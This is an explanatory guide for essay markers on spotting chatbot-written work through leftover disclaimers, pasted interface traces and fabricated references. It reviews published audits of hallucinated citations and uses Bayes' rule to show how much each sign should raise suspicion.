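The best-known disclaimer, "As an AI language model", belongs to one of the two rarest groups. Only 43 of the 500 documents contained a phrase of that kind, while 245 mentioned a cutoff. A marker who searched only for "AI language model" would have missed more than nine in ten of the documents.

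The table does not show how often machine-written text contains any of these features, because Glynn found the documents by searching for such phrases. A paper was unlikely to enter the collection if its authors had deleted the chatbot's remarks. The order of the rows also depends partly on which phrases Glynn searched for.

A rough comparison suggests that such searches miss most papers written with a chatbot's help. Gray (2024), in *ChatGPT "contamination"*, estimated that at least 60,000 papers published in 2023 had help from a language model, based on a sudden rise in words that chatbots use unusually often, such as "intricate" and "meticulously". Gray put the number of known papers with obvious phrases like "As an AI language model" at a few dozen, or about one in a thousand of that total. Neither figure is exact, since the 60,000 include papers that a model only polished and the few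 dozen are only the cases that somebody had noticed, but better counting would not close so large a gap.

Glynn's collection probably includes a few documents that contain no chatbot text. About 34 of them are dated before 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Glynn kept these because no reputable index confirmed the dates and unscrupulous publishers can falsify them. False dates may explain most of these cases, but a person could also have written a phrase that happens to resemble a chatbot's.

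These features are also less reliable in student essays than in papers. Glynn treats "I" as a giveaway because articles with several authors normally use "we". A student essay has one author, who may be expected to write "I", so the pronoun is a sign only if it plainly refers to the chatbot. A warning about a "last knowledge update" is a much more reliable sign in student essays, because it refers to a chatbot's training.

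Editors and reviewers missed all of these leftover chatbot phrases before publication, though Glynn notes that light proofreading would have removed them. Major academic publishers produced 20.8% of the documents, and nearly all of those publishers require authors to declare AI use. Teachers with many essays to read can presumably miss such phrases too.

### The PLOS ONE case

In March 2024 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a study by Shoukat and colleagues comparing blended learning with traditional teaching. Its reference list still contained the words "Regenerate response". After someone noticed them, the editors checked all 76 references and found that 18 appeared not to exist. The journal retracted the article in April.

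The stray label was harmless in itself, and Glynn compares it to a small misspelling. But it gave the editors a reason to check the references, which peer reviewers, copy-editors and typesetters had all passed. Without the label, Glynn suggests, the missing works might never have been noticed. A marker can likewise treat leftover chatbot text as a reason to look up every source in the essay.

The retraction did less to establish who wrote the article. According to Glynn, it included a claim that the only tool used was Grammarly, a writing assistant. The label points to ChatGPT, and its place in the reference list suggests that somebody pasted at least some of the references from ChatGPT, but neither fact shows who wrote the text of the study.

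Other journals' explanations were also incomplete. Only 15 of the 500 documents had been corrected, and 11 of those had a formal notice. Four notices named ChatGPT, and another named Grammarly and the paraphrasing tool QuillBot. The notice about the infant's case report described the use of AI as a breach of policy but gave a different reason for the withdrawal. One notice mentioned only "nonstandard phrases".

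### Newer traces and their innocent causes

Interface labels go out of date. "Regenerate response" comes from early releases of ChatGPT, so it is unlikely to appear in an essay written in 2026. Wikipedia editors, who deal with large amounts of pasted chatbot text, list more recent leftovers on the site's "Signs of AI writing" page. Most of these can also turn up in an essay a student wrote.

| Trace | How it gets into the file | How it can appear in a student's own essay |
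|---|---|---|
| Placeholder code such as "turn0search0" | ChatGPT shows a link to a source, and pasting can leave code in its place | The student asked the chatbot about one fact and pasted in the answer |
| A tracking tag naming ChatGPT at the end of a link | The chatbot adds the tag to links it gives as sources | The student found a source through the chatbot and then read it, or copied the link from someone else |
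| Stray asterisks and hash signs | Some copy buttons keep Markdown, a notation for bold text and headings | The student takes notes in an app that uses Markdown |
| Unfilled blanks such as "Your Name" in brackets | The chatbot wrote a template for the user to complete | The student started from an ordinary template |
| A mixture of straight and curly quotation marks | Pasted marks keep their shape, while the word processor curls typed ones | The student pasted a quotation from a website or used a citation tool |

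The first two traces are the most useful for telling where a passage came from. Wikipedia's editors first saw "turn0search0", a code no person would type, in February 2025. The number at the end rises as the chatbot's answer goes on. The editors saw the code in text pasted into Wikipedia's editing window, but a word processor may keep the link instead, so the code may be rarer in student files.

A tracking tag is a short addition to a web address that shows a site where a visitor came from. Wikipedia's editors consider the ChatGPT tag near-definitive proof that ChatGPT was involved, but not proof that it wrote the text, since some people use a chatbot only to find citations for sentences they have already written. In an essay, the tag is good evidence of AI-assisted research but very little evidence of AI writing. Tagged sources also tend to be real, because the chatbot adds the tag to pages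 it is citing, although chatbots with search sometimes give addresses that never existed.

#### Quotation marks

Andy Buschmann, who teaches at the University of Michigan, built a free tool that looks for mixed quotation marks. Buschmann (2025), in *AIDetection*, argues that chatbots write straight quotation marks and apostrophes because their training text, which includes a lot of computer code, is mostly plain text. Word processors turn the marks a student types into curly ones, so an essay with both kinds may contain pasted passages. The tool counts each kind and searches for the names of chatbots in case the student has acknowledged using one. It marks the file red if it finds a mixture and no acknowledgement, and gives no verdict if all the marks are straight.

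Wikipedia's editors describe ChatGPT differently, saying that it and DeepSeek typically produce curly quotation marks, that Gemini and Claude typically do not, and that some chatbots mix the two in a single answer. The accounts may differ because they are based on different versions of ChatGPT. If the editors are right, a passage pasted from ChatGPT, the most familiar chatbot, can match the student's own typing, and the tool will miss it.

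Buschmann tried the tool on an upper-level undergraduate writing class that allowed AI if students acknowledged it. After the second long essay, a compulsory survey asked students when they should acknowledge AI and whether they had done so, with a promise that owning up would not affect their grades. Every student the tool had flagged for unacknowledged use turned out to have used AI.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because Buschmann reports no numbers (the exercise did not have ethics approval as research) and does not say how many unflagged students had also used AI. The class had largely ignored the acknowledgement rule, so even a poor test would have been right about most of the students it flagged. Many students also did not realise that Grammarly's AI features counted, so some of those who admitted using AI may only have corrected their grammar. Buschmann offers the tool as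 a first indication of possible AI use, not as evidence of cheating.

A student who quotes three websites and types the rest of an essay will often produce mixed marks without using a chatbot, so I would give them almost no weight in a misconduct case.

### Do current models still write disclaimers?

Wikipedia's editors say that chatbots' disclaimers have changed. Older models often wrote that their information ran only to a certain date. Newer chatbots, which search the web or read documents the user supplies, sometimes fail to find what they need and write that the information is limited or not widely documented. They may then guess. A 2025 edit to an article about the mountain Studniční hora stated that information about its animals was "limited in the provided search results" and then described what the mountain "likely supports". When the missing facts concern a person's private life,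 chatbots often claim that the person keeps it private.

These newer disclaimers are harder for a marker to use as evidence. "The provided search results" is still a giveaway, because nobody provides search results to a person writing an essay. But a careful student might write that something is "not extensively documented in readily available sources", and might be right. The marker can't tell from that sentence alone whether a chatbot wrote it, but can look for the sources that the essay describes as scarce.

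There is little direct evidence on how often current models still call themselves AI without being asked. Alex Reinhart, a researcher who has studied ChatGPT's style, told the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY that some patterns in earlier versions had shrunk or disappeared in later ones. Those patterns concern style, not disclaimers, but they show how quickly a list of signs can become outdated. Some models still state their limits, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it declined to supply references, but such a refusal doesn't have to contain the word "AI".

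### What Wikipedia and arXiv do about the two signs

Two large online publishers now treat fabricated references and leftover chatbot disclaimers as grounds for action. In August 2025, English Wikipedia editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete certain AI-generated pages without the usual week of discussion, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. The rule, titled "LLM-generated pages without human review", covers pages that "could only plausibly have been generated by large language models" and that editors can assume nobody properly reviewed, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a page by Wikipedia volunteers who remove poor AI content.

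Under Wikipedia's rule, a page can be deleted if it contains "communication intended for the user" or clearly wrong citations. 404 Media gives "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and "as a large language model" as examples of the first. Stylistic signs count for much less. According to the rule's page, quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, features such as curly quotation marks "should not, on their own, serve as the sole basis" for deciding that AI wrote a page.

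In March 2026, Wikipedia's English-language editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, except for copy-editing one's own writing and for translation. Once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, they may undo that person's other edits without reviewing each one, under the rules on the "Presumptive removal of AI-generated content" page. Since September, the English site's visual editor has also warned users who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden data.

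A university could not fairly copy the rule on past edits, because a student wrongly judged on the basis of an earlier case may lose a degree, while an editor who wrongly removes a paragraph can put it back.

A search for fabricated references would also catch little of the AI-written student work on Wikipedia. Wiki Education, an organisation that helps university classes write Wikipedia articles as coursework, examined articles written since ChatGPT's launch that a detector had flagged as AI-written. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, only 7% had fake sources, but more than two-thirds contained unsupported citations. These figures cover only articles the detector flagged, so they may not hold for AI-written coursework in general.

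arXiv, the site where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, acts against authors. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced penalties for any submission containing "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". In that case, Dietterich wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". 404 Media quotes the examples given, which were hallucinated references and comments from the model such as "would you like me to make any changes?" Another was a note that a table's data were illustrative and that the author should fill in the real numbers.

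Research Information quotes the penalty as a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept a paper before its author can post it on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder second stage to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases", typically until the author has submitted three such papers. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page, which may be why the two accounts differ.

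arXiv's rule does not depend on who wrote the paper. Authors may use a language model, and the offence is failing to check what it produced. Moderators who find a leftover comment therefore don't have to work out how many of the other paragraphs came from a chatbot. A course could adopt the same test, and it would cover students who used AI with permission. The rule is weaker where it treats a hallucinated reference as incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output, because people can make up references too. A rule against citing works that do not exist would cover both.

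Enforcement may be harder than the wording suggests. An early reaction in Times Higher Education was headlined *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. arXiv relies on detection software and reader complaints, and Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that detection tools have a "short useful lifetime", because the models change and authors adapt to the checks.

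## How to establish that a reference does not exist

Wikipedia and arXiv can act on a fabricated reference without deciding who wrote the rest of the text, but someone must first establish that the cited work does not exist. No catalogue lists everything ever published, so a marker who finds nothing knows only that the sources they searched don't list the work under the search terms they used.

### Three questions to ask of each reference

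Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, propose checking, in order of difficulty, whether a work cited in a computing dissertation exists, whether its details match the reference, and whether it supports the claim. A fabricated reference fails the first check, a corrupted reference fails the second, and an unsupported citation fails the third.

To check whether a reference exists, the marker tries its web link or its DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers register for an article and that a browser can open as a link. The marker also searches for the title in indexes such as Google Scholar, PubMed (for medicine) or Crossref, the agency through which most academic publishers register DOIs, allowing for typing errors, altered subtitles and translated titles. To check the reference's details, the marker compares the authors, year, journal,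 volume and pages with the index's record. To check whether the source supports the claim, the marker reads the abstract or the cited passage. This is slow, so Ali and Elawady do it only for a sample, starting with the references behind the dissertation's main claims.

A chatbot with web search can do much of the first two stages, and Ali and Elawady supply prompts for this. The first prompt asks the chatbot to check whether each work exists, link to its record, and report whether the title matches exactly or only roughly. The link is the most useful part of the answer because the marker can open it.

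To test these prompts, Ali and Elawady took 100 references from student dissertations and planted faults in 20 of them, making 10 cite non-existent works and corrupting the details of 10 that cited real works. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 10 non-existent works. Gemini Flash 3.5 caught 9 and missed one whose title closely resembled a real one. Claude also noticed "several" of the corrupted references, but the paper gives no number.

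Ten planted works are too few to show how reliable either chatbot is. A chatbot that normally catches three in four would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. More importantly, Ali and Elawady don't report how many of the 80 untouched references the chatbots wrongly flagged. If a chatbot wrongly flagged one in ten of them, a marker would have had eight false alarms along with the ten correct flags. They also did not test the third stage.

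A harder test gave much worse results. Xu and colleagues asked thirteen chatbots to judge 100 references from published papers, half of them valid. Average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. Baidu's ERNIE did best, at 56%, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. GPT-5 accepted just 8 of the valid ones. The valid references seem to have come from those that Xu and colleagues' own software had failed to match, so they were unusually hard to find, and the chatbots' search setting may not have worked. Ali and Elawady's chatbots were also newer. The two tests are therefore compatible, and both support using a chatbot to draw up a shortlist for a person to check. Ali and Elawady also recommend manual review instead of automatic rejection.

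### Why a failed search proves little

A Dutch judge has found sources that a university had called non-existent. Searches can miss genuine works for ordinary reasons. Theses, workshop papers and technical reports are often absent from the main indexes, and older books may have no DOI. The parish accounts cited in a history essay might exist only in a county record office, whose catalogue is the place to look. A student who read a German book may have translated its title into English, and a search for the English title would probably find nothing.

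Authors also shorten titles. Xu and colleagues searched Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science index, for a 2019 paper cited as "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" and could not find it. The paper is real, but its full title spells out the abbreviations and adds a long subtitle. Searching by author and conference works better in such cases. Searching by author would also find Neeson's *Commoners*, despite the wrong year and publisher in the corrupted reference.

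Ali and Elawady's first stage flags a reference as soon as its DOI or link fails, which is too quick. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes much computing research, displays some unregistered codes that look like DOIs, so a student can copy one correctly and still submit one that doesn't work. Web pages also disappear, though the Wayback Machine may still have a copy.

Automated checks can wrongly report working links as dead. When Rao and colleagues tested links from three chatbots automatically, between 6.6% and 17.0% of each chatbot's links returned a refusal, mostly from academic publishers that block automated visitors. Software that behaves like an ordinary browser could open 99.7% of a sample of the refused pages. A marker should therefore click on any links that a checking tool lists as dead before drawing a conclusion.

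PDF files can also cause false alarms. Software that copies text out of a PDF can lose the spaces between words, break a reference at the end of a line or skip part of the reference list. The checking program then searches for a title or DOI that the student never wrote.

### The 17% that became 0.14%

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be matched to any real item, and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. A reader then asked how the figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of failures. İlter withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026).

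İlter's first program read the references from PDFs. If the space after a DOI was lost, the program treated the next words as part of the DOI and recorded a broken identifier when the lookup failed. Of the 154 references it labelled as broken links, 116 had extra text at the end of the DOI and 33 were missing part of the DOI. The program also mistook what were probably pieces of tables and captions for references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

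For the second version, İlter used the source files that produced the papers' PDFs, which yielded 9,281 references, up from 5,514. Software confirmed 8,645 of them, and İlter reviewed another 326 individually. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated.

The first version flagged 939 references as phantoms, but none of the thirteen fabricated references was among them. The software confirmed 652 of the 939 as real works, and 208 did not match any entry in the papers' bibliographies. Nine of the thirteen were in papers that the first version had failed to read.

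The new figure is not exact either. Claude drafted the individual verdicts and İlter reviewed them, but no second person checked them independently. Four references remained unresolved, though counting all four as fabricated would raise the rate only to 0.19%. It helps markers to copy references from the student's original word-processor file, where there is one, and to compare the text of a failed search with what appears on the page.

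İlter's second version also distinguishes references the software searched for and did not find from references it could not check, for instance because a database did not respond. This difference is lost when a marker writes only "I couldn't find it", so it helps to record where and how one searched.

Even a completed search did not reliably identify fabricated references. İlter's software found no match for 37 references, and for 12 more it found that the identifier belonged to a different work and could not find the title. Only 5 of these 49 were fabricated. The other eight fabricated references had titles similar enough to real ones to count as partial matches. Two of the thirteen fabricated references had the correct arXiv identifier of a real paper but invented authors or an altered title, so they are arguably corrupted references. A working link is therefore not enough, and the marker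 has to compare the page it opens with the entry in the essay.

### From "not found" to "does not exist"

*Testing Our Foundations*, a paper by Denny, Barbre and colleagues for a February 2027 conference, set a stricter standard. The researchers started with 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021, and used software and a first round of manual coding to narrow these to 464 candidates. In 225 of them, the listed authors did not match the database record for the title. The other 239 were attributed to computing-education publications, but their titles had no match in Semantic Scholar, a free index.

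Reviewers then searched for each candidate by hand, and a second reviewer checked those without a credible record. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if it also contained details they could show to be false. Thirty references in 14 papers met that standard. Thirteen cited works that do not exist. The other 17 gave a real title with at least some invented authors, so they are corrupted references, though a chatbot may well have produced them.

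Some authors who were suspected early on had done nothing wrong. In 229 of the 828 references that the reviewers coded as having mismatched authors, the printed paper was correct and the error was in the ACM's data. One record split the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar".

Denny and colleagues required a demonstrably false detail, which is worth copying because it gives a misconduct panel something it can check. One of the thirty cited a paper on pages 974 to 980 of a 2023 conference's proceedings, in which no paper begins on page 974. Xu and colleagues went through the complete proceedings of a 2021 conference to confirm that they did not include a paper called "Heimdallr". Unlike the web, a journal issue or conference volume has a contents page that lists everything in it.

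To check Harrow and Pellington's article, a marker would first look for the *Journal of Midland Agrarian History* in a library catalogue or a register of periodicals. If the journal exists, the contents page of volume 31, issue 2 would show what begins on page 114. A wrong page number alone could be a slip, but most of Denny and colleagues' thirty had more than one false detail.

Asking the supposed author can also settle the question. In Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*, two academics confirm that they did not write papers the editorial attributes to them. One of them, Skrentny, had never submitted anything to the journal named in the reference. This won't work if the author is dead or, like Harrow and Pellington, invented.

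Naser also checked how many references labelled as hallucinated were real. GPT-4.1-mini, with web search, looked up a sample of 75 and judged 8 (10.7%) to be real. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%, and the chatbot may have mistaken a mention of a work for the work itself.

Other audits had far more false alarms. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined papers from six language technology conferences. Software found suspicious references in 2,950 of them, and manual checks confirmed 295.

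| Audit | Source of the references | Flagged for checking | Left after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser | Chatbots asked for sources | 75 references (a sample) | 67 not confirmed as real (89%) |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and computer security papers | 2,530 references | 603 untraceable works (24%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology papers | 2,950 papers | 295 papers with at least one hallucinated reference (10%) |
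| Denny and colleagues | Computing-education papers | 464 references | 30 with invented details (6%), 13 of them to non-existent works |
| İlter | Surveys of language models | 326 references | 13 fabricated references (4%) |

The audits chose what to flag in different ways, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. Much of the gap between Naser's and the others arises because Naser's references all came from chatbots, which invent many works, so most of the references that a search failed to find were fabricated. Published papers contain very few fabricated references, and the genuine works that a search misses easily outnumber them. None of these counts comes from student essays, where the share of fabricated references probably ranges from very low to very high. A marker who searches carefully by hand will raise fewer false alarms than this software did.

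Several flagged references in one bibliography are stronger evidence of fabrication than one. In Sakai and colleagues' audit, 5% of the papers with one flagged reference contained a hallucinated one, compared with 61% of those with four and all ten papers with nine or more. They also counted references that resembled a real paper but had at least two important details wrong, so their definition of hallucinated includes some corrupted references.

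### Fabricated works that a search finds

A fabricated reference can be mistaken for a real one because a search seems to confirm it. Ben Williamson, who studies education at the University of Edinburgh and edits a journal, describes a case in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). In December 2025 an author submitted a paper citing a 2021 article, supposedly by Williamson, called "Education governance and datafication" in the *European Educational Research Journal*. Williamson has published in that journal and writes about all three subjects in the title, but he never wrote the article. A Google search brought up the same title with a different year and journal, credited to Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, who have written together but did not write that paper.

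Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how a non-existent work can get into an index. Google Scholar reads the bibliographies of the papers it covers and tries to match each entry to a document. If it can't find one, it may create a record from the entry alone, with the label "CITATION" in front of the title. The record has no abstract and usually no link to the text, but it shows how often other papers have cited the work. Tay examined one such record, for a non-existent article attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva, that had 43 citations.

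Some of the papers citing the reference are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That suggests human error, although Tay found the papers so poor that even their dates are doubtful. The "CITATION" label does not show that a work is fabricated. Print-only works can have the label, and Tay's own blog posts have it because scholars have cited them.

A chatbot can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, it answered that the article existed and linked to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version only sometimes identified the article as fake. The marker therefore has to check whether the linked page contains the article or only mentions it.

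A high citation count, even in a respected index, is not enough to show that a work exists. Fabricated works were cited well before chatbots. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) reports that a made-up article, "The art of writing a scientific article", had almost 400 citations in Web of Science, a selective commercial index. Its supposed journal did not exist either. According to *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), the reference was originally an example of the publisher Elsevier's preferred format and ended up in real papers through careless writing and checking.

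According to Sakai and colleagues, Google Scholar lists a non-existent paper, supposedly from a 2024 language-technology conference, and other papers have cited it. A student who copied that listing would hand in a fabricated reference without having used a chatbot.

Indexes can also attach a faulty reference to a real work. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report that Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited one of his publications. The cited title only resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, and he did not recognise the reference as his own.

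A work counts as found only when the marker reaches the work itself or a record made by someone who had it, such as the publisher's page with an abstract or the catalogue of a library that owns a copy. However, Tay warns that some library systems generate what looks like a catalogue entry for any reference, real or not, including a button for requesting a copy.

### How many references to check

Checking a bibliography of twenty references at two minutes each takes forty minutes, so sixty such essays take forty hours. Many markers will instead check a few references at random, which is much less effective than it feels.

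Suppose two of an essay's twenty references are fabricated and the marker checks five at random. The chance that the first fabricated reference is among the fifteen left unchecked is 15/20, and if it is, the chance that the second is too is 14/19, so the marker misses both about 55% of the time. Checking ten references lowers that to 24%, and it takes fourteen to bring it below 10%. If only one reference is fabricated, a check of five misses it 75% of the time. Single fabrications may be common, since almost nine in ten of the published papers in which Xu and colleagues found invalid references contained only one.

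A marker who checks only a sample of references is more likely to find fabricated ones by skipping the works they already know. If they recognise eight of twenty references as standard works, and the two fabricated ones are among the other twelve, a random check of five from those twelve misses both only 32% of the time. A chatbot is also more likely to have invented the obscure references. A sample chosen this way overstates how much of the whole bibliography is fabricated, so the marker should not report the result as a rate.

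A chatbot can also check the whole list first, so that the marker only has to look up the references it could not confirm and open the links for the rest. One fabricated reference is a good reason to check all the others by hand, because fabricated references tend to appear together in the same paper. Eleven of the thirteen in İlter's study were in two of the fifty papers.

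## How far each sign raises the probability of machine writing

Once a marker has confirmed that a cited work does not exist, the probability that a chatbot wrote the essay depends on how common machine-written essays are in the pile, how often they contain a fabricated reference, and how often essays by people do. Bayes' rule calculates the probability from these three quantities.

### Bayes' rule with 1,000 essays

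The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability of something with the probability of its opposite. If 20% of essays are machine-written, the odds that any one of them is machine-written are 20 to 80, or 0.25. In this form the rule is:

> odds after seeing the sign = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that the essay is machine-written before the marker considers the sign, and it determines the starting odds. The likelihood ratio is the share of machine-written essays that show the sign (the true-positive rate) divided by the share of human-written essays that show it (the false-positive rate). Dividing odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

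Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of essays are machine-written, and that a fabricated reference appears in 10% of machine-written essays and 0.5% of human-written ones. The likelihood ratio is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20, so finding a fabricated reference raises the odds that an essay is machine-written from 0.25 to 5, and the probability from 20% to 83%.

| | Fabricated reference | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
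| Machine-written | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Human-written | 4 | 796 | 800 |
| All essays | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

Of the 24 essays with a fabricated reference, 20 (83%) are machine-written, and students wrote the other four themselves.

Finding no fabricated reference lowers the probability of machine writing only from 20% to about 18%. This is because 90% of machine-written essays and 99.5% of human-written ones contain none, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.905.

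Finding a fabricated reference changes the probability much more than finding none, because fabricated references are rare in both groups but 20 times rarer in human-written essays. Even if no human had ever made up a reference, the likelihood ratio for a clean bibliography could not fall below 0.9, the share of machine-written essays that also have one. A clean bibliography would be reassuring only if most machine-written essays had fabricated references. If 90% of them did, finding none would lower the probability to 2.5%.

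### How often machine-written essays contain a faulty reference

The longer the reference list, the more likely a chatbot is to get at least one reference wrong. If each reference has the same probability *p* of being faulty, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one faulty reference in a list of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| References in the list | Error rate 11.4% | Error rate 3% |
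|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 70% | 26% |
| 20 | 91% | 46% |
| 40 | 99% | 70% |

The first rate is the lowest that Naser found among ten models without web search, and it includes corrupted references as well as fabricated ones. The second is the lowest rate of invented web addresses that Rao and colleagues found among systems with search.

Errors are not independent, however. A chatbot may get a whole list right on a familiar subject and most of it wrong on an obscure one. If the error rate is 3% in half of all essays and 19.8% in the other half, the average is still 11.4%, but the share of ten-reference essays with at least one fault falls from 70% to 58%. If a fifth of the essays contained all the faulty references, that share could be at most 20%. The table therefore probably overstates the true-positive rate for a given average error rate.

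The table also describes the chatbot's answer, not what a student hands in. The nearest thing to a measurement on student work is in the University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It*, which describes an assignment in two chemistry courses. Students wrote essays with ChatGPT, Claude or the university's own chatbot and had to check every reference it suggested.

Of 456 references the chatbots generated, 47% contained at least one wrong element, typically the year, issue or volume. The library calls these elements fabricated, but a reference to a real article with the wrong issue number is corrupted, so 47% is not the share of references to works that do not exist. In an average essay, about 26% of references had wrong titles, which is probably closer to that share, although a reference to a real work can also have a wrong title.

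The students had explicit instructions to correct their bibliographies, yet 49% of their final reports still contained fabricated references. If they had submitted the chatbots' references unchanged, almost every report would probably have contained a faulty one. At an error rate of 47%, even a list of five references would include at least one faulty reference 96% of the time. Checking therefore seems to have removed all the faulty references from about half the reports, assuming the library used "fabricated" in the same broad sense for both figures.

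The 49% figure is not a reliable true-positive rate for AI-written essays in general. The assignment required students to get references from a chatbot, which made faults more likely than in essays where they could find their own. It also warned them about false references and made checking part of the task, which made faults less likely. The project dates from 2023, so some of the references probably came from models that few students still use. The essays were AI-assisted by design, and no comparison group wrote without a chatbot.

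Still, the Michigan result shows that the 10% in the worked example could be much too low. If 49% of machine-written essays contained a fabricated reference and the false-positive rate stayed at 0.5%, finding one would raise the probability from 20% to 96%, and finding none would lower it to 11%.

### How often people cite works that no one can find

Untraceable references existed long before chatbots, and old bibliographies can show how common they were. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles).

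Zhao and colleagues' software searched a large index for the title of each reference and matched 95.1% of them. After the software removed items that were not academic works and reread badly extracted titles, 1.54% of references remained unmatched. A Google Scholar search then found some of these. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. The researchers treat the earlier level as ordinary error and count only the excess as hallucinated.

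By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues extended the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across the four collections. The method cannot be used to identify which unmatched references a chatbot invented, so the estimate applies only to the collections as a whole. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more excess references (correlation 0.44), which supports the view that chatbots caused much of the rise.

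For a marker, the rate of untraceable references before chatbots matters more than the rise since. Zhao and colleagues inspected the early failures, and most seemed to come from formatting problems and works missing from the indexes. If 1.54% is a rough failure rate for ordinary references, a human-written list of ten would contain at least one untraceable entry 14% of the time. Machine-written lists might contain one 70% of the time, as in the table above. The likelihood ratio is then about 5, so a failed search raises a 20% prior probability of machine writing only to 55%. Failing to find a work is therefore much weaker evidence than establishing that it does not exist.

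Most of the increase came from papers with only a few unmatched references. On SSRN, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 7.4 percentage points, and the share with half or more unmatched rose by 2.0 points. Chatbot use and human error both commonly produce a single untraceable entry in an otherwise sound list.

#### Confirmed fabrications before and after chatbots

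Audits that look for references to nonexistent works give much lower rates. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports an audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. One in 2,828 papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the audit found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000.

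The two audits of biomedical papers disagree widely. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly one hallucinated reference for every seven papers. Topaz's audit found only one affected paper in 458 for the same year, but it counted references individually judged to be fabricated and may have missed many. Zhao and colleagues' excess may include references that became harder to match for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as more citations of very recent work. The low 2023 figure is still useful for estimating the false-positive rate, because some of that year's fabrications probably came from chatbots, which would make the human share even smaller.

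Other fields also had few untraceable references before chatbots became common. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 0.76% to 0.98% of computer science papers each year from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. About four in five of the invalid references were untraceable, and the rest had wrong details. Denny and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated only if it had a demonstrably false detail. Their collection began in 2021, but they found hallucinated references only in papers from 2025 and 2026.

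People can also spread a faulty reference by copying it. Xu and colleagues found sixteen papers that cited a real work, AugMix, under the same wrong title, and traced the error to a "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers. In their survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% admitted pasting in reference data without checking it.

An entirely invented reference can spread in the same way. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced a made-up article with almost 400 citations to a conference paper template, where it was a sample entry that some authors seem to have forgotten to delete. In the twelve citing papers Harzing could read, it was first in the reference list six times and last three times. It appeared in fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 papers in the most affected conference series. A student who types an essay into a department's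 template could also leave in a sample reference.

#### Students who made up references

Evidence about published authors may not apply to students, who used to admit to something much closer to fabrication. Christensen Hughes and McCabe (2006), in *Academic Misconduct within Higher Education in Canada*, surveyed students at 11 institutions in 2002 and 2003. In the survey, 17% of undergraduates and 9% of graduate students said they had fabricated or falsified a bibliography at least once in the past year. Among first-year students asked about high school, the figure was 30%. Among undergraduates, 44% called it trivial cheating or not cheating at all, compared with 12% of academic staff.

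Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report* includes an earlier survey by McCabe, from 1999. In the report, 11% of Kansas State students admitted the behaviour, compared with 23% at colleges without an honour code and 16% at colleges with one.

These figures count students, not essays, and "falsifying" a bibliography can include listing real books the student never opened. The Canadian survey had response rates of only about 5% to 25%. But the figures show that students were making up references long before chatbots could do it for them. If 17% of students made up references in one essay out of ten, the false-positive rate would be 1.7%, more than three times the rate in the worked example.

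The table shows how much this matters, keeping the prior at 20% and the true-positive rate at 10%.

| Basis for the false-positive rate | Rate | Probability after finding a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers in 2023, from Retraction Watch | 0.035% | 99% |
| Worked example | 0.5% | 83% |
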